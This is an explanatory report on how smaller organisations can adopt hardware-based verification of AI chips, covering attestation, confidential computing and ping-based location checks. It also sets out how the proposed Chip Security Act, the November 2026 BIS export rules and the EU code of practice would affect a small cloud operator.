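# Adoption of hardware-based verification of AI compute by smaller organisations

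## What hardware-based verification is and who carries it out

Hardware-based verification of AI compute means proving a fact about an AI chip, or the work running on it, with evidence that the hardware itself produces or protects. Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, usually counted in chips or chip-hours. The fact may be where a chip is, which firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a device) it runs, or whether the owner of a machine can read what a customer is doing on it. Governments are interested mostly because of export controls, and customers because they put their data and models on machines they don't own.

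A cloud company in Malaysia might own 400 AI chips and rent them out by the hour. It would count as a smaller organisation if it had no dedicated hardware-security team, which is usually also true of a university lab or non-profit that owns or rents a few chips. The company's supplier might ask it to show that all 400 chips are still in the data centre that received them. A hospital that wants to rent 16 of the chips might ask for proof that they run unmodified firmware and that the company's administrators can't read patient records. The company could answer both requests with a signed letter, and hardware-based verification is used when such a letter isn't enough.

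On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, announced that cloud companies outside the US that rent out its graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip) will have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the software lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips, and that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, uses the records in its audits. A year earlier, NVIDIA had described the same service as opt-in and said its purpose was fleet health and uptime.

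### Keys, signed statements and isolation

Every proof of this kind starts from a secret key inside the chip. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, has keys fused into it at manufacture and checks the signature on its firmware each time it starts. The root of trust is the part that holds the identity key, and all later checks depend on it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a reference design from the Internet Engineering Task Force, uses the term for components that someone has to vouch for because no evidence about them exists. NVIDIA vouches for the H100's root of trust. The Malaysian company can't build or replace this part, which comes with the chip.

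In attestation, the hardware uses the key to sign a statement about its identity, firmware and configuration, which another party can check. According to *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), attestation on NVIDIA's chips combines the fused identity with signed measurements of firmware and configuration. A measurement is in effect a fingerprint of a piece of software, which changes if the software changes. The hospital would receive a signed list of these fingerprints for each of its 16 GPUs.

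The list of measurements is useful only when compared with reference values, which are the known-good measurements of firmware and software. If the company installs a firmware update and the reference values still cover only the previous version, the check fails even though the chips are genuine and the update is fine.

The verifier is the party or service that makes the comparison, such as NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. A hospital could in principle make the comparison itself. But in *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest*, a draft standard for publishing reference values, Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2024) consider it unrealistic to expect this of everyone who relies on an attestation. The evidence is too complex, so a specialised verifier usually does the work.

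Confidential computing addresses the hospital's other worry by running a workload in a hardware-isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's operator cannot read. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes how current processors from Intel and AMD isolate a whole virtual machine, and how an encrypted channel extends the protection to the GPU. The hospital can keep its records encrypted and release the key only after the isolated environment has passed attestation. Birkholz and colleagues say a manufacturer can use the same arrangement to protect an AI model on devices that its customers own.

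Hardware-based verification serves outsiders who don't want to rely on a company's word, whereas most security work protects the company against outsiders. The hospital doesn't want to depend on the company's administrators, and the supplier doesn't want to depend on the company's stock list. A small operator therefore can't complete the verification alone, however skilled its staff. It always needs a key, a set of reference values or a verdict from somebody else.

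Verifying what the company's customers do with the chips is harder, because a GPU with genuine firmware can train a forbidden model as easily as a permitted one. *Who Governs the Machine?* similarly argues that knowing an AI agent (software that acts on a user's behalf) runs on verified hardware isn't enough for governance.

### Locating a chip by timing its replies

An ordinary attestation covers identity and software but not location. Satellite positioning is an unreliable way to fill this gap. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that the signals often can't get through data-centre walls. They are also easy to fake. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites an attack that cost researchers about $200.

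The alternative is ping-based location verification, also called delay-based. A landmark server, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a request. The chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the landmark times the exchange. No signal can travel faster than light, so the round-trip time puts a ceiling on the distance:

$$d \le v \cdot \frac{t}{2}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between chip and landmark, $v$ is the signal speed and $t$ is the round-trip time. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If the reply comes back after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, and the chip is at most 5 × 200 = 1,000 km away.

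A single landmark gives only a rough location, but that is often good enough. Hainan, in the far south of China, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip said to be in Malaysia that replies to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is not in mainland China. Export-control officials may not need to know more than that. With several landmarks, the verifier can draw a circle around each one and find the area where the circles overlap. Scott Best of the chip firm Rambus describes doing this with three servers in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, and says that authenticated connections solve the problem of whether to believe the replies.

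The formula gives only an upper bound on distance, and in real networks that bound is loose. IAPS traces a data packet from Moscow to New York that travels 11,050 km to cover a distance of 7,500 km. Congestion and the time the chip takes to sign its reply also increase the estimate. If the Malaysian company's connection takes an indirect route and the reply takes 25 milliseconds, the circle grows to a radius of 2,500 km and includes Hainan, so an honest operator cannot show that its chips are outside China. Small operators at badly connected sites would presumably have this problem more often than large ones, and they depend on someone having placed a landmark nearby.

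A verifier who worries about radio or satellite links, which are faster than fibre, can use the vacuum speed of 300 km per millisecond instead. The 10-millisecond reply then puts the chip within 1,500 km of the landmark. No cheat can beat that limit, but IAPS expects the stricter version to fail often for chips that really are near a landmark, perhaps in more than half of cases.

Deliberately delaying a reply can make a chip's position less certain, but can't make it appear closer to a single landmark. To make a smuggled chip look close, someone has to produce a valid signature from nearby, for instance by copying the key out of the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, treat this as a real weakness when the adversary has physical access to the chip. They propose recognising each GPU by physical quirks of its hardware. In small-scale tests they re-identified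 up to 100% of chips, but the method is still a proof of concept.

### What works now and what still needs research

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms into tiers by how close they are to use. Seven monitor computing, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. Some appear in more than one tier because they have an easy version and a hard one.

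| Tier | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Production systems or functional prototypes exist | Cloud usage and billing records; recognising AI workloads in cooperative clouds; power monitoring; trade-data analysis; physical inspection; refusal of service by cloud providers; export controls; compute licensing through reports |
| Near-term | Needs engineering, no fundamental research | Recognising AI workloads despite evasion; customer identity checks; location checks in software; chip registries; attestation with commercial chips; external limits on cluster size; controls on the chipmaking supply chain |
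| Requires R&D | Plausible, no working prototype | On-chip metering of computation; attestation of what a workload did; proof of training; claims backed by a separate tamper-proof processor; attestation that withstands hostile states; hardware off-switches; remote disablement; licences enforced by the chip |
| Speculative | Concept only | Approval of training runs by several parties' keys; networking limits built into chips; remote disablement, on political grounds |

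The top tier includes billing records, inspections and export controls, which are administrative tools, and power meters, which sit outside the chip. No method in this tier relies on proof from the chip itself. Attestation and software location checks are one tier lower, labelled "near-term".

That rating now looks too cautious where owners cooperate. Ansari published in April 2026, took the more conservative view wherever sources disagreed, and acknowledged that cloud companies already use attestation commercially. In May, NVIDIA made Fleet Intelligence, which includes attestation, generally available. The software also estimates location from server telemetry and communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

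Until recently, industry publicly doubted that location checks were feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the tracking requirements of the Chip Security Act, a US bill, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But one of the bill's cosponsors says NVIDIA's representatives were privately telling him that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, points to working prototypes on H100 chips. NVIDIA is now making its own tool compulsory, so it's hard to argue that location checks can't work at all, but it's still unclear how well they hold up against an owner who is determined to cheat. The protections on an H100 were built for clouds with many customers, and Ansari notes that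 they don't protect the GPU's operation against physical attack.

Support for older chips is also limited. NVIDIA planned the location feature first for its Blackwell generation, which has more attestation features than the earlier Hopper and Ampere chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. daily.dev's summary of the May release, *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence for Real-Time GPU Fleet Visibility and Optimization*, lists support for the integrity check only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin. If the Malaysian company's 400 chips are H100s, which are Hopper chips, it could install the software but not use that check.

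Isolation, which keeps the operator out of a customer's workload, is already a commercial product. Ansari's "requires R&D" label applies to proving what a workload did, such as that a developer ran a particular safety test or left a prohibited dataset out of training. Ansari reports that isolation doesn't work across several GPUs at once, which would be a problem for a hospital that wants 16. But that claim comes from earlier work by Petrie and colleagues, who also reported that NVIDIA had suggested adding multi-GPU support in its next generation, so the claim is probably out of date for newer chips.

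On-chip metering and proof of training are both unfinished. A meter would count the operations a chip performs, so that a regulator could tell whether a training run had crossed a legal threshold. The H100 already has performance counters, but engineers designed them for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through the firmware. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop a trustworthy version, plus four more years before enough chips have it. In proof of training, the developer saves snapshots of the model during training, and a verifier reruns parts of the training to check whether the results match. Ansari found no protocol that is both efficient and provably secure. A small cloud company can't adopt either method yet, and would get metering only when it bought new chips.

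### Who does which part of the work

Only the chip designer can install the keys, sign the firmware, vouch for the root of trust and publish reference values. Few small organisations design chips, but a start-up with its own AI chip would have to do all of this before its customers could verify anything.

A server builder adds a mainboard, processors, network cards and more firmware. Birkholz and colleagues call such a machine a composite device, and its trustworthiness depends on checks of all its parts. A small builder therefore has to supply reference values for its own firmware and renew them at every update. Distributors and device owners may have to do the same, since Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues list them among the possible providers of reference values. For example, a university that modifies the standard software on its cluster may have to define what counts as "known-good" for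 that software.

Resellers have no cryptographic task, but they hold records that location checks rely on. A location check produces a distance, which has to be compared with where the chip is supposed to be. IAPS suggests pairing the checks with a registry of each chip's serial number, buyer and country of deployment. A reseller holds much of that information, and if it enters the wrong site, an honest customer's chips will appear to have been diverted. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, expects NVIDIA's new measures to affect sales partners with operations abroad, especially in Malaysia and Singapore. One example is International Computer Concepts, an Illinois firm that set up its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia this year.

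The cloud provider does most of the daily work. The Malaysian company has to install NVIDIA's software agent on its GPU servers, keep their firmware at versions that the verifier recognises, switch on isolation for customers who want it and let the timing requests through its network. The agent is free, and NVIDIA said when it first described the service that the software can only read data and can't change a GPU's configuration. But the company still needs someone who can work out whether a failed check was caused by a stale reference value, a bad network route or a missing chip.

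A tenant, such as the hospital or a small AI developer, has to decide which results to accept and what to do when one is bad. The amount of work depends on the arrangement. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the cloud company gets a verdict from the verifier and shows it to each tenant, much as a traveller shows a passport. In the background-check model, the tenant receives the raw evidence and passes it on to a verifier. The passport model is less work for small tenants, but it stops working if the verifier is unreachable.

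The outside verifier could be an auditor, a public body or a specialised firm. A small organisation doing this work would need current reference values for every product it checks. With Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA does the verifying itself. It also designs the GPUs, provides their reference values and now decides who must take part. This is convenient for a company with 400 chips, since one tool from one supplier covers most of the job. But the company can't appeal to anyone else if it thinks a verdict is wrong, and a customer who doesn't trust NVIDIA can't get a second opinion.

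Small organisations can also hold more than one role. A university that buys GPUs for its own researchers is both cloud provider and tenant, and the same two or three administrators often do both jobs.

### Adoption, support and access

People discussing smaller organisations tend to conflate three questions that each need their own evidence: whether these organisations can adopt verification, whether support helps them do so, and whether adoption changes who gets compute.

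Measuring adoption requires counting organisations. Stanciuc reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which is good evidence that the software runs at scale. But a single hyperscaler (a very large cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google) could account for all of them. The Malaysian company's 400 chips would be about 0.4% of the total. Much better evidence of adoption would be how many operators of that size have working checks and how long they took to set them up.

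Finding out whether support helps organisations adopt verification requires comparing similar organisations with and without it. Support here includes subsidies, shared services and technical assistance, which is expert help, training, tools or templates from a government or its contractor. NVIDIA's free software is also a kind of support, but the company offers it to all owners of its data-centre GPUs and is now requiring non-US cloud companies to use it. A rise in use therefore won't show whether making the software free made any difference.

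Verification could plausibly increase or reduce access to compute. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, argue that reliable location evidence could lower the compliance burden on chip owners and make governments less inclined to extend export controls to more countries. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, also predicts that verification will remove trust and security barriers to AI adoption. If they're right, the Malaysian company could get more chips and customers, but it could lose its supplier if it can't pass the checks. O'Gara and colleagues think governance should concentrate on the largest AI developers and leave start-ups and academics alone, but NVIDIA's requirement, as reported, depends on a company's business and location and doesn't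 exempt small companies.

Every small operator could also adopt verification without any change in their access to chips, if the obstacle was price or scarce supply. Testing this would require data on who got chips, what they paid and how long they waited, before and after the checks began.

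## What laws and proposed rules require of smaller firms

US law does not yet require small firms in general to use hardware-based verification. NVIDIA's requirement to use Fleet Intelligence is a supplier's condition, not a legal one, and BIS's November 2026 export rules require licences and customer checks. Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447), which would require a security mechanism for every advanced AI chip sent abroad.

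The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by voice vote on 26 March 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), the bill had gained urgency a week earlier, when prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server builder Super Micro for allegedly diverting NVIDIA chips to Chinese buyers. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the text includes the Chip Security Act and that both chambers still had to vote on it as of 9 December.

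The details below come from *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which the bill's Republican sponsor offered to the House defence bill on 28 June. Some of its wording is weaker than in the March version, and negotiators may have changed more since then.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Act would cover chips and servers that US export-control lists already class as advanced, if their makers designed or marketed them for data centres. It would not cover gaming cards, ordinary processors or network switches, so a university abroad that trains models on gaming cards would have no duties under it. Chips inside the US would also be exempt. There is no minimum order, so even a single H100 sent to Malaysia would be covered.

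Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism has to show whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Huizenga lists several that would qualify:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
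- periodic attestations that all chips are accounted for, made by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that the Secretary considers reliable;
- ping-based location verification through a landmark server, using software or firmware;
- any other mechanism that the Secretary finds can show this with significant confidence.

"Attestation" here means a company's own statement, which no chip has to sign. This option suits hyperscalers best, because it requires the US company to keep continuous, secure control over how the chips are operated, repaired and disposed of. Amazon could probably do that in its own data centre in Malaysia. The Malaysian company with 400 chips would need the Secretary to declare it reliable, and the amendment gives no criteria for doing so. Otherwise, it would probably have to accept auditors or ping-based checks.

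The company couldn't choose between them, because the Secretary decides and may set different mechanisms for different regions and parties. Commerce could use this discretion to set lighter requirements for small owners. But the amendment bases the choice on national security, foreign policy and the risk of diversion, so a small company in a country known for smuggling might well get the stricter checks.

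It's also unclear who would have to run the mechanism. *Action Alert* (2026), from FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, describes the mechanism as a requirement on chip manufacturers. But the amendment applies the requirement to the chip, and directs Commerce to ask the public which categories of people it should bind. It clearly exempts only factories that make chips to other companies' designs.

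Resellers would be subject to the record-keeping provisions. Commerce could keep a register of the location and current user of each exported chip, and could demand information for it from anyone involved in the chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, distribution or export. A two-person reseller would have to comply, just as NVIDIA would. Breaking these rules would violate the Export Control Reform Act, under which civil fines can reach twice the value of a transaction. For a shipment of 400 chips at an assumed $30,000 each, the fine could reach $24 million.

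The timetable would be tight for a firm without trade lawyers. Commerce would have 210 days to report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to issue the final rule. If it used all that time, small firms would learn who has to do what only about three months before the final rule. Commerce would also review stronger mechanisms after two years and could take up to two more years to require them.

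Failed checks might also have to be reported. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March version of the bill, which required the final rule to include a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted. The June version says the rule "may" include this duty. Both allow a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before reporting. The Malaysian company would need that time if a slow network route had caused the failure.

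### The case for the Act and the objections

The main argument for the Act is that smugglers can defeat paperwork and visual checks. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a case in which the defendants allegedly staged dummy servers at a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and attach labels. In another, prosecutors accused three people of plotting to send 600 restricted NVIDIA chips to China. Because that is only 200 more than the Malaysian company owns, there is good reason not to exempt every small order.

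These cases also count against the Act's option of periodic audits. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" doesn't have to mean random, so owners could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Even a surprise visit could fail if the auditors only count servers, because some could be dummies. Auditors would be much harder to fool if they required a signed reply from each chip.

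Supporters also expect verification to make exports easier. The Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), the original version of the bill, presents the mechanisms as a way to allow more flexible controls and larger shipments to more countries. The June version requires Commerce to include any recommendations for such flexibility in its report to Congress, but does not require it to relax any controls. A small foreign buyer would face the verification requirement within a year, but might never get easier access to chips.

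Industry's best-known objection is that chip tracking may be infeasible. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that NVIDIA privately assured one of the bill's cosponsors that it is feasible, but this is a weak reply because the company never put it in writing. The bill itself is a stronger reply because it requires only techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment, and on-site audits plainly are. That limit protects chipmakers from an impossible demand but might not help small owners, who could face on-site audits because the cheaper remote check wasn't ready.

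David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, argued in August 2025 that backdoors and kill switches in chips would be a gift to hackers. The amendment doesn't direct Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing (making a chip stop working outside a set area), anything else that meaningfully undermines a chip's cybersecurity, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. The last point also helps small owners, who can't easily replace older chips. The register would still be a security risk, because a list of where every exported AI chip is and who uses it would be worth stealing.

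Another worry is that foreign customers will buy chips from countries that don't attach such checks. The Act would let Commerce waive its requirements only after finding that they unduly burden US competitiveness, that they conflict with national security, and that other export-control powers haven't dealt with the problem of foreign chips. Commerce would also have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis 30 days before granting a waiver. A small firm couldn't get a waiver by showing that compliance is too expensive. Commerce would have to analyse costs before choosing mechanisms, but it wouldn't have to consider small firms separately.

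### The export rules of November 2026

Small firms are already subject to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies with a US headquarters or parent don't need the licence if the exporter reports the transaction.

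This exemption depends on a company's nationality, not its size. If the Malaysian company orders eight more GPUs, the seller needs a licence, but a hyperscaler's Malaysian subsidiary can receive thousands without one. The requirement also applies to transfers within each of the five countries, so a reseller in Kuala Lumpur needs a licence to sell used H100s to a local firm. International Computer Concepts, the Illinois firm with a hub in Malaysia, could presumably receive chips for its own use under the exemption, but would need a licence to resell them to a Malaysian customer.

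The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list, so the requirements may extend to small firms in other countries. Konstantin Pilz of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative, said that smuggling networks will probably have to shift to Japan, Taiwan and Europe (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*).

BIS has also restricted what overseas data centres do with chips they already have. A data centre needs a licence if it provides "significant" compute to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations:

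$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per operation}$$

An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s. The Malaysian company's 400 H100s total 6.3 million TPP, so it couldn't cross the threshold even if it rented every chip to Chinese customers. But a small company can come under the rule by upgrading its chips without adding any. If this one had 400 of the newer B200s, at about 36,000 TPP each, it could cross the threshold by renting 334 of them to Chinese customers.

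A smaller firm could also reach the threshold through linked data centres, which BIS counts together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether this applies to them. Small clouds that pool their GPUs to compete with larger ones should probably check too.

Even below the threshold, BIS requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. A hyperscaler has staff for this, but a small provider that rents out GPUs by the hour may know little more about a customer than a company name and a credit card number, and now has to find out who owns the customer's parent company. If a change in its customers takes it over the threshold, the provider needs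 a licence. Data centres that were above the threshold before the rule have until 17 February 2027 to get one. Work on commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt.

None of this requires hardware-based verification, which would be of limited use here anyway. A chip can sign a statement about its firmware, but it can't show who owns the company that rents it. Evidence of a chip's location might help a small buyer's supplier obtain a licence, since BIS is worried about diversion, but the rule doesn't provide for faster treatment of applications that include it.

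The remote-access rule does not cover providers inside the US, Rogelberg reports, even though US data centres supply about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips. A small cloud company in Texas can therefore rent a Chinese firm the same chips that a competitor in Malaysia might need a licence to offer. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the main issues to include the threshold and the method for adding up linked sites.

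### Two other ways of allowing for size

The AI Diffusion framework, which BIS published in January 2025, would have been more lenient with small buyers. It would have limited chip exports to most countries, including Malaysia, but orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year would have been exempt from licensing and wouldn't have counted towards the country's limit. That is about 1,700 H100s, or more than four times the Malaysian company's entire stock.

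Large operators could apply for approved status, which gave them much higher limits. To qualify, they had to meet security conditions, including standards based on FedRAMP High, a strict baseline for cloud services that the US government uses. A hyperscaler could spread the cost of meeting them over hundreds of thousands of chips. A company that wanted 5,000 chips was over the limit for the exemption, and approval might not have been worth the cost for an order that size, so it would have needed ordinary licences within the country's limit.

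BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the framework, and the November rule formally rescinded it, so there is no evidence of how the exemption would have worked in practice. A smuggler could have exploited it by splitting a large order among several shell companies. The 600 chips in the alleged smuggling plot would have fitted within a single company's yearly allowance without any splitting.

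The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, draws its line according to the model. Developers can sign the voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security commitments are for developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training has taken more than $10^{25}$ operations. If an H100 achieves about $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second in practice, the Malaysian company's 400 chips would need

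$$\frac{10^{25}}{400 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about two years. A small developer renting them for a month would be nowhere near the line.

But even a start-up with few employees would reach it by renting 10,000 H100s for a month. The code doesn't exempt such a company, though it allows small and medium-sized companies to comply in simplified ways and to ask the EU's AI Office for support with some commitments, such as finding outside evaluators.

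| Rule | Size limit | Effect on a Malaysian company with 400 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act, June 2026 version | None | Further chips from abroad would need a security mechanism |
| BIS rule, licences for five countries | None | Sellers need a licence for each new order |
| BIS rule, remote access | 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s | No licence, but customer checks |
| AI Diffusion framework (rescinded) | 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s | Could have bought 400 more without a licence |
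| EU code, security commitments | $10^{25}$ training operations | None directly; applies to the model's developer |

A seller can check a limit on chip purchases against its own sales records. Checking a limit on training compute requires knowing how the developer used the chips, and without on-chip metering, the EU's threshold still relies largely on what developers report. The chip limit is easier to enforce, but it would treat a hospital and a weapons laboratory the same if they placed the same order.

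### Why most verification proposals leave small-scale compute alone

Proposals for verifying AI development, as opposed to chip exports, mostly concern large-scale compute. O'Gara and colleagues, for example, want governance to concentrate on the largest developers. The models that worry governments most have so far required enormous training runs, which few organisations can afford. Checking a few dozen developers is also far less intrusive than checking every university with a GPU cluster.

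Large runs are easier to catch, too. Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that inspectors examine a random sample of chips for traces of forbidden training. If a run uses a share $p$ of all chips and the inspectors examine $n$ of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one chip from the run is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

Suppose a country has 100,000 AI chips and inspectors examine 50 at random. They would have a 99.5% chance of examining at least one chip from a run that uses 10,000 chips, but only a 5% chance if the run uses 100. To have a 99.5% chance with the smaller run, they would have to examine about 5,000 chips.

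Some proposals set much lower thresholds. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have states monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The hospital that rents 16 chips would be just within the limit, but the Malaysian company would be far above it. The treaty is meant to stop the development of superintelligence, and a high threshold would be risky because better training methods could let a small cluster do what only a large one can do now. A developer could also split a forbidden training run among many small sites.

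Rules with a high threshold can still affect small organisations. If a large developer rents the Malaysian company's 400 chips as part of a bigger run, inspectors checking that run would have to check those chips too. Contracts can also pass requirements on to small firms. A developer that has signed the EU code has to protect its model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and the code's security measures include confidential computing with attestation where appropriate. The developer will probably ask its suppliers for the same protection, and the Malaysian company would then have to provide it or lose the customer, even though the code places no duty on the company.

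## What it takes to run verification on an AI server

The Malaysian company will find the hospital's request much harder to meet than its supplier's request, because the processor, the GPUs and several outside services must all work together before the hospital can safely send patient records.

Data-centre GPUs usually come eight to a server, so the company's 400 H100s fill 50 servers and the hospital's 16 would fill two.

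### One check, step by step

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* covers a developer who runs a secret model on someone else's server. The hospital is in a similar position, but it needs to protect patient records instead of a model.

The company first turns on isolation, which requires a server processor that supports AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. These encrypt the memory of a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one). An administrator enables the feature in the server's start-up settings, installs a suitable operating system and switches the GPUs to confidential mode before the virtual machine starts. On an eight-GPU H100 server, NVIDIA protects all eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them inside a single virtual machine.

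A competent Linux administrator could probably do this from NVIDIA's guides, so many small owners could manage it, but there are a lot of settings to get right. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* covers one eight-GPU server in nine layers, down to the version of the processor's security firmware, and divides responsibility for the layers among the server maker, the operator, the model's owner and others. The hospital can't do this step, because a tenant has no access to the start-up settings.

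The verifier then sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before. A program inside the virtual machine collects signed evidence from the processor and the GPUs, and ties it to the nonce to show that the evidence is fresh. NVIDIA's attestation tool can collect and check the GPU evidence with a single command, so an ordinary system administrator at a small tenant can do it. On H100 servers the evidence also covers the switches, so the hospital has 24 NVIDIA devices to check across its two servers.

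The verifier next checks the signatures. Each chip has a certificate that leads back, through a chain of other certificates, to one that the chipmaker issued for itself. The verifier also has to find out whether the chipmaker has revoked any of these certificates, for instance because a key leaked. NVIDIA runs an online service that reports whether its certificates are valid, revoked or unknown, and the processor's maker has to provide similar information. Small owners and tenants can check the chain with free software, but they depend on the chipmakers for the revocation data.

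The verifier can now compare the measurements with reference values. NVIDIA publishes a signed file for each version of its driver (the software that controls the GPU) and another for each version of the GPU's firmware. According to NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide*, its attestation tool downloads the right files automatically. The hospital still needs reference values for its own software inside the virtual machine. A small AI developer with a good engineer could produce them, but most hospitals would probably have to pay a software supplier to do it.

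The hardest part to check is the firmware that starts the virtual machine, because the cloud provider usually supplies it. France's national cybersecurity agency (ANSSI) found that no cloud provider let customers check every stage from this firmware to the running application. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) notes that providers often don't release the firmware for review or let customers change it. A small cloud company could do better than a hyperscaler here by renting the hospital whole servers and letting it choose the firmware. ANSSI says that technical solutions for this arrangement already exist, but a small tenant is unlikely to have the expert engineers that ANSSI says are needed to design one securely.

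The verifier also has to confirm that the processor and GPU evidence come from the same machine. A GPU report alone shows only that a genuine GPU in the right state exists somewhere. The shared nonce shows that both reports were produced for the same request. To link them to one machine, the verifier relies on the software in the virtual machine, which it has just checked and which set up the encrypted channel to the GPUs. Intel considers combined attestation more secure than checking the GPU alone, because the GPU depends on the processor's protected area to manage the data going in and out. Writing such a verifier is specialist work, so a small tenant would use a service such as Intel Trust Authority.

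Finally, a key service confirms who is asking for the decryption key and that the verifier has approved the machine, then sends the key over a secure channel into the protected memory. The Malaysian company shouldn't run this service, even if it has the staff, because the hospital would have to trust the company with the key. The hospital could run one itself or rent one from a specialist. But ANSSI warns that a separate key service adds another way for the system to fail, because the application goes down if the cloud, the key service or the link between them does.

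According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't delay individual requests to a model. NVIDIA also recommends repeating it regularly, since an attestation report covers only the moment the hardware produced it.

### Updates and mixed hardware

If the company installs new GPU firmware before the reference values are up to date, the key service will withhold the key and the hospital's application may not start after the next reboot. The company should first look up whether NVIDIA supports the new firmware with its driver, then try it on a test server and have the hospital approve the new reference values. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* has similar procedures for other kinds of change:

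| Change | Work to repeat | Who would do it for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware, driver or the server's operating system | Check that NVIDIA supports the combination; update reference values before releasing real keys | Cloud company, then whoever controls the keys |
| Software inside the virtual machine | Take new measurements; approve them; keep the old values in case of a rollback | Hospital or its software supplier |
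| Verifier or key service | Run tests that should pass and tests that should fail; check the logs | Whoever runs the service |
| Encrypted data or its key | Register the new version; retire the old key | Hospital |

Emergency repairs are awkward for two small organisations. The company can restart or replace a virtual machine to restore the service, but NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* specifies that if the repair changes a measured component, the keys stay locked until someone has reviewed, approved and registered the new measurement. If the company makes such a repair on a Saturday night, someone at the hospital has to be available to approve it. Some repairs also can't be undone. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that eight-GPU Hopper servers used in confidential mode can't return to firmware version 1.7.1 or earlier once they have 1.8.0.

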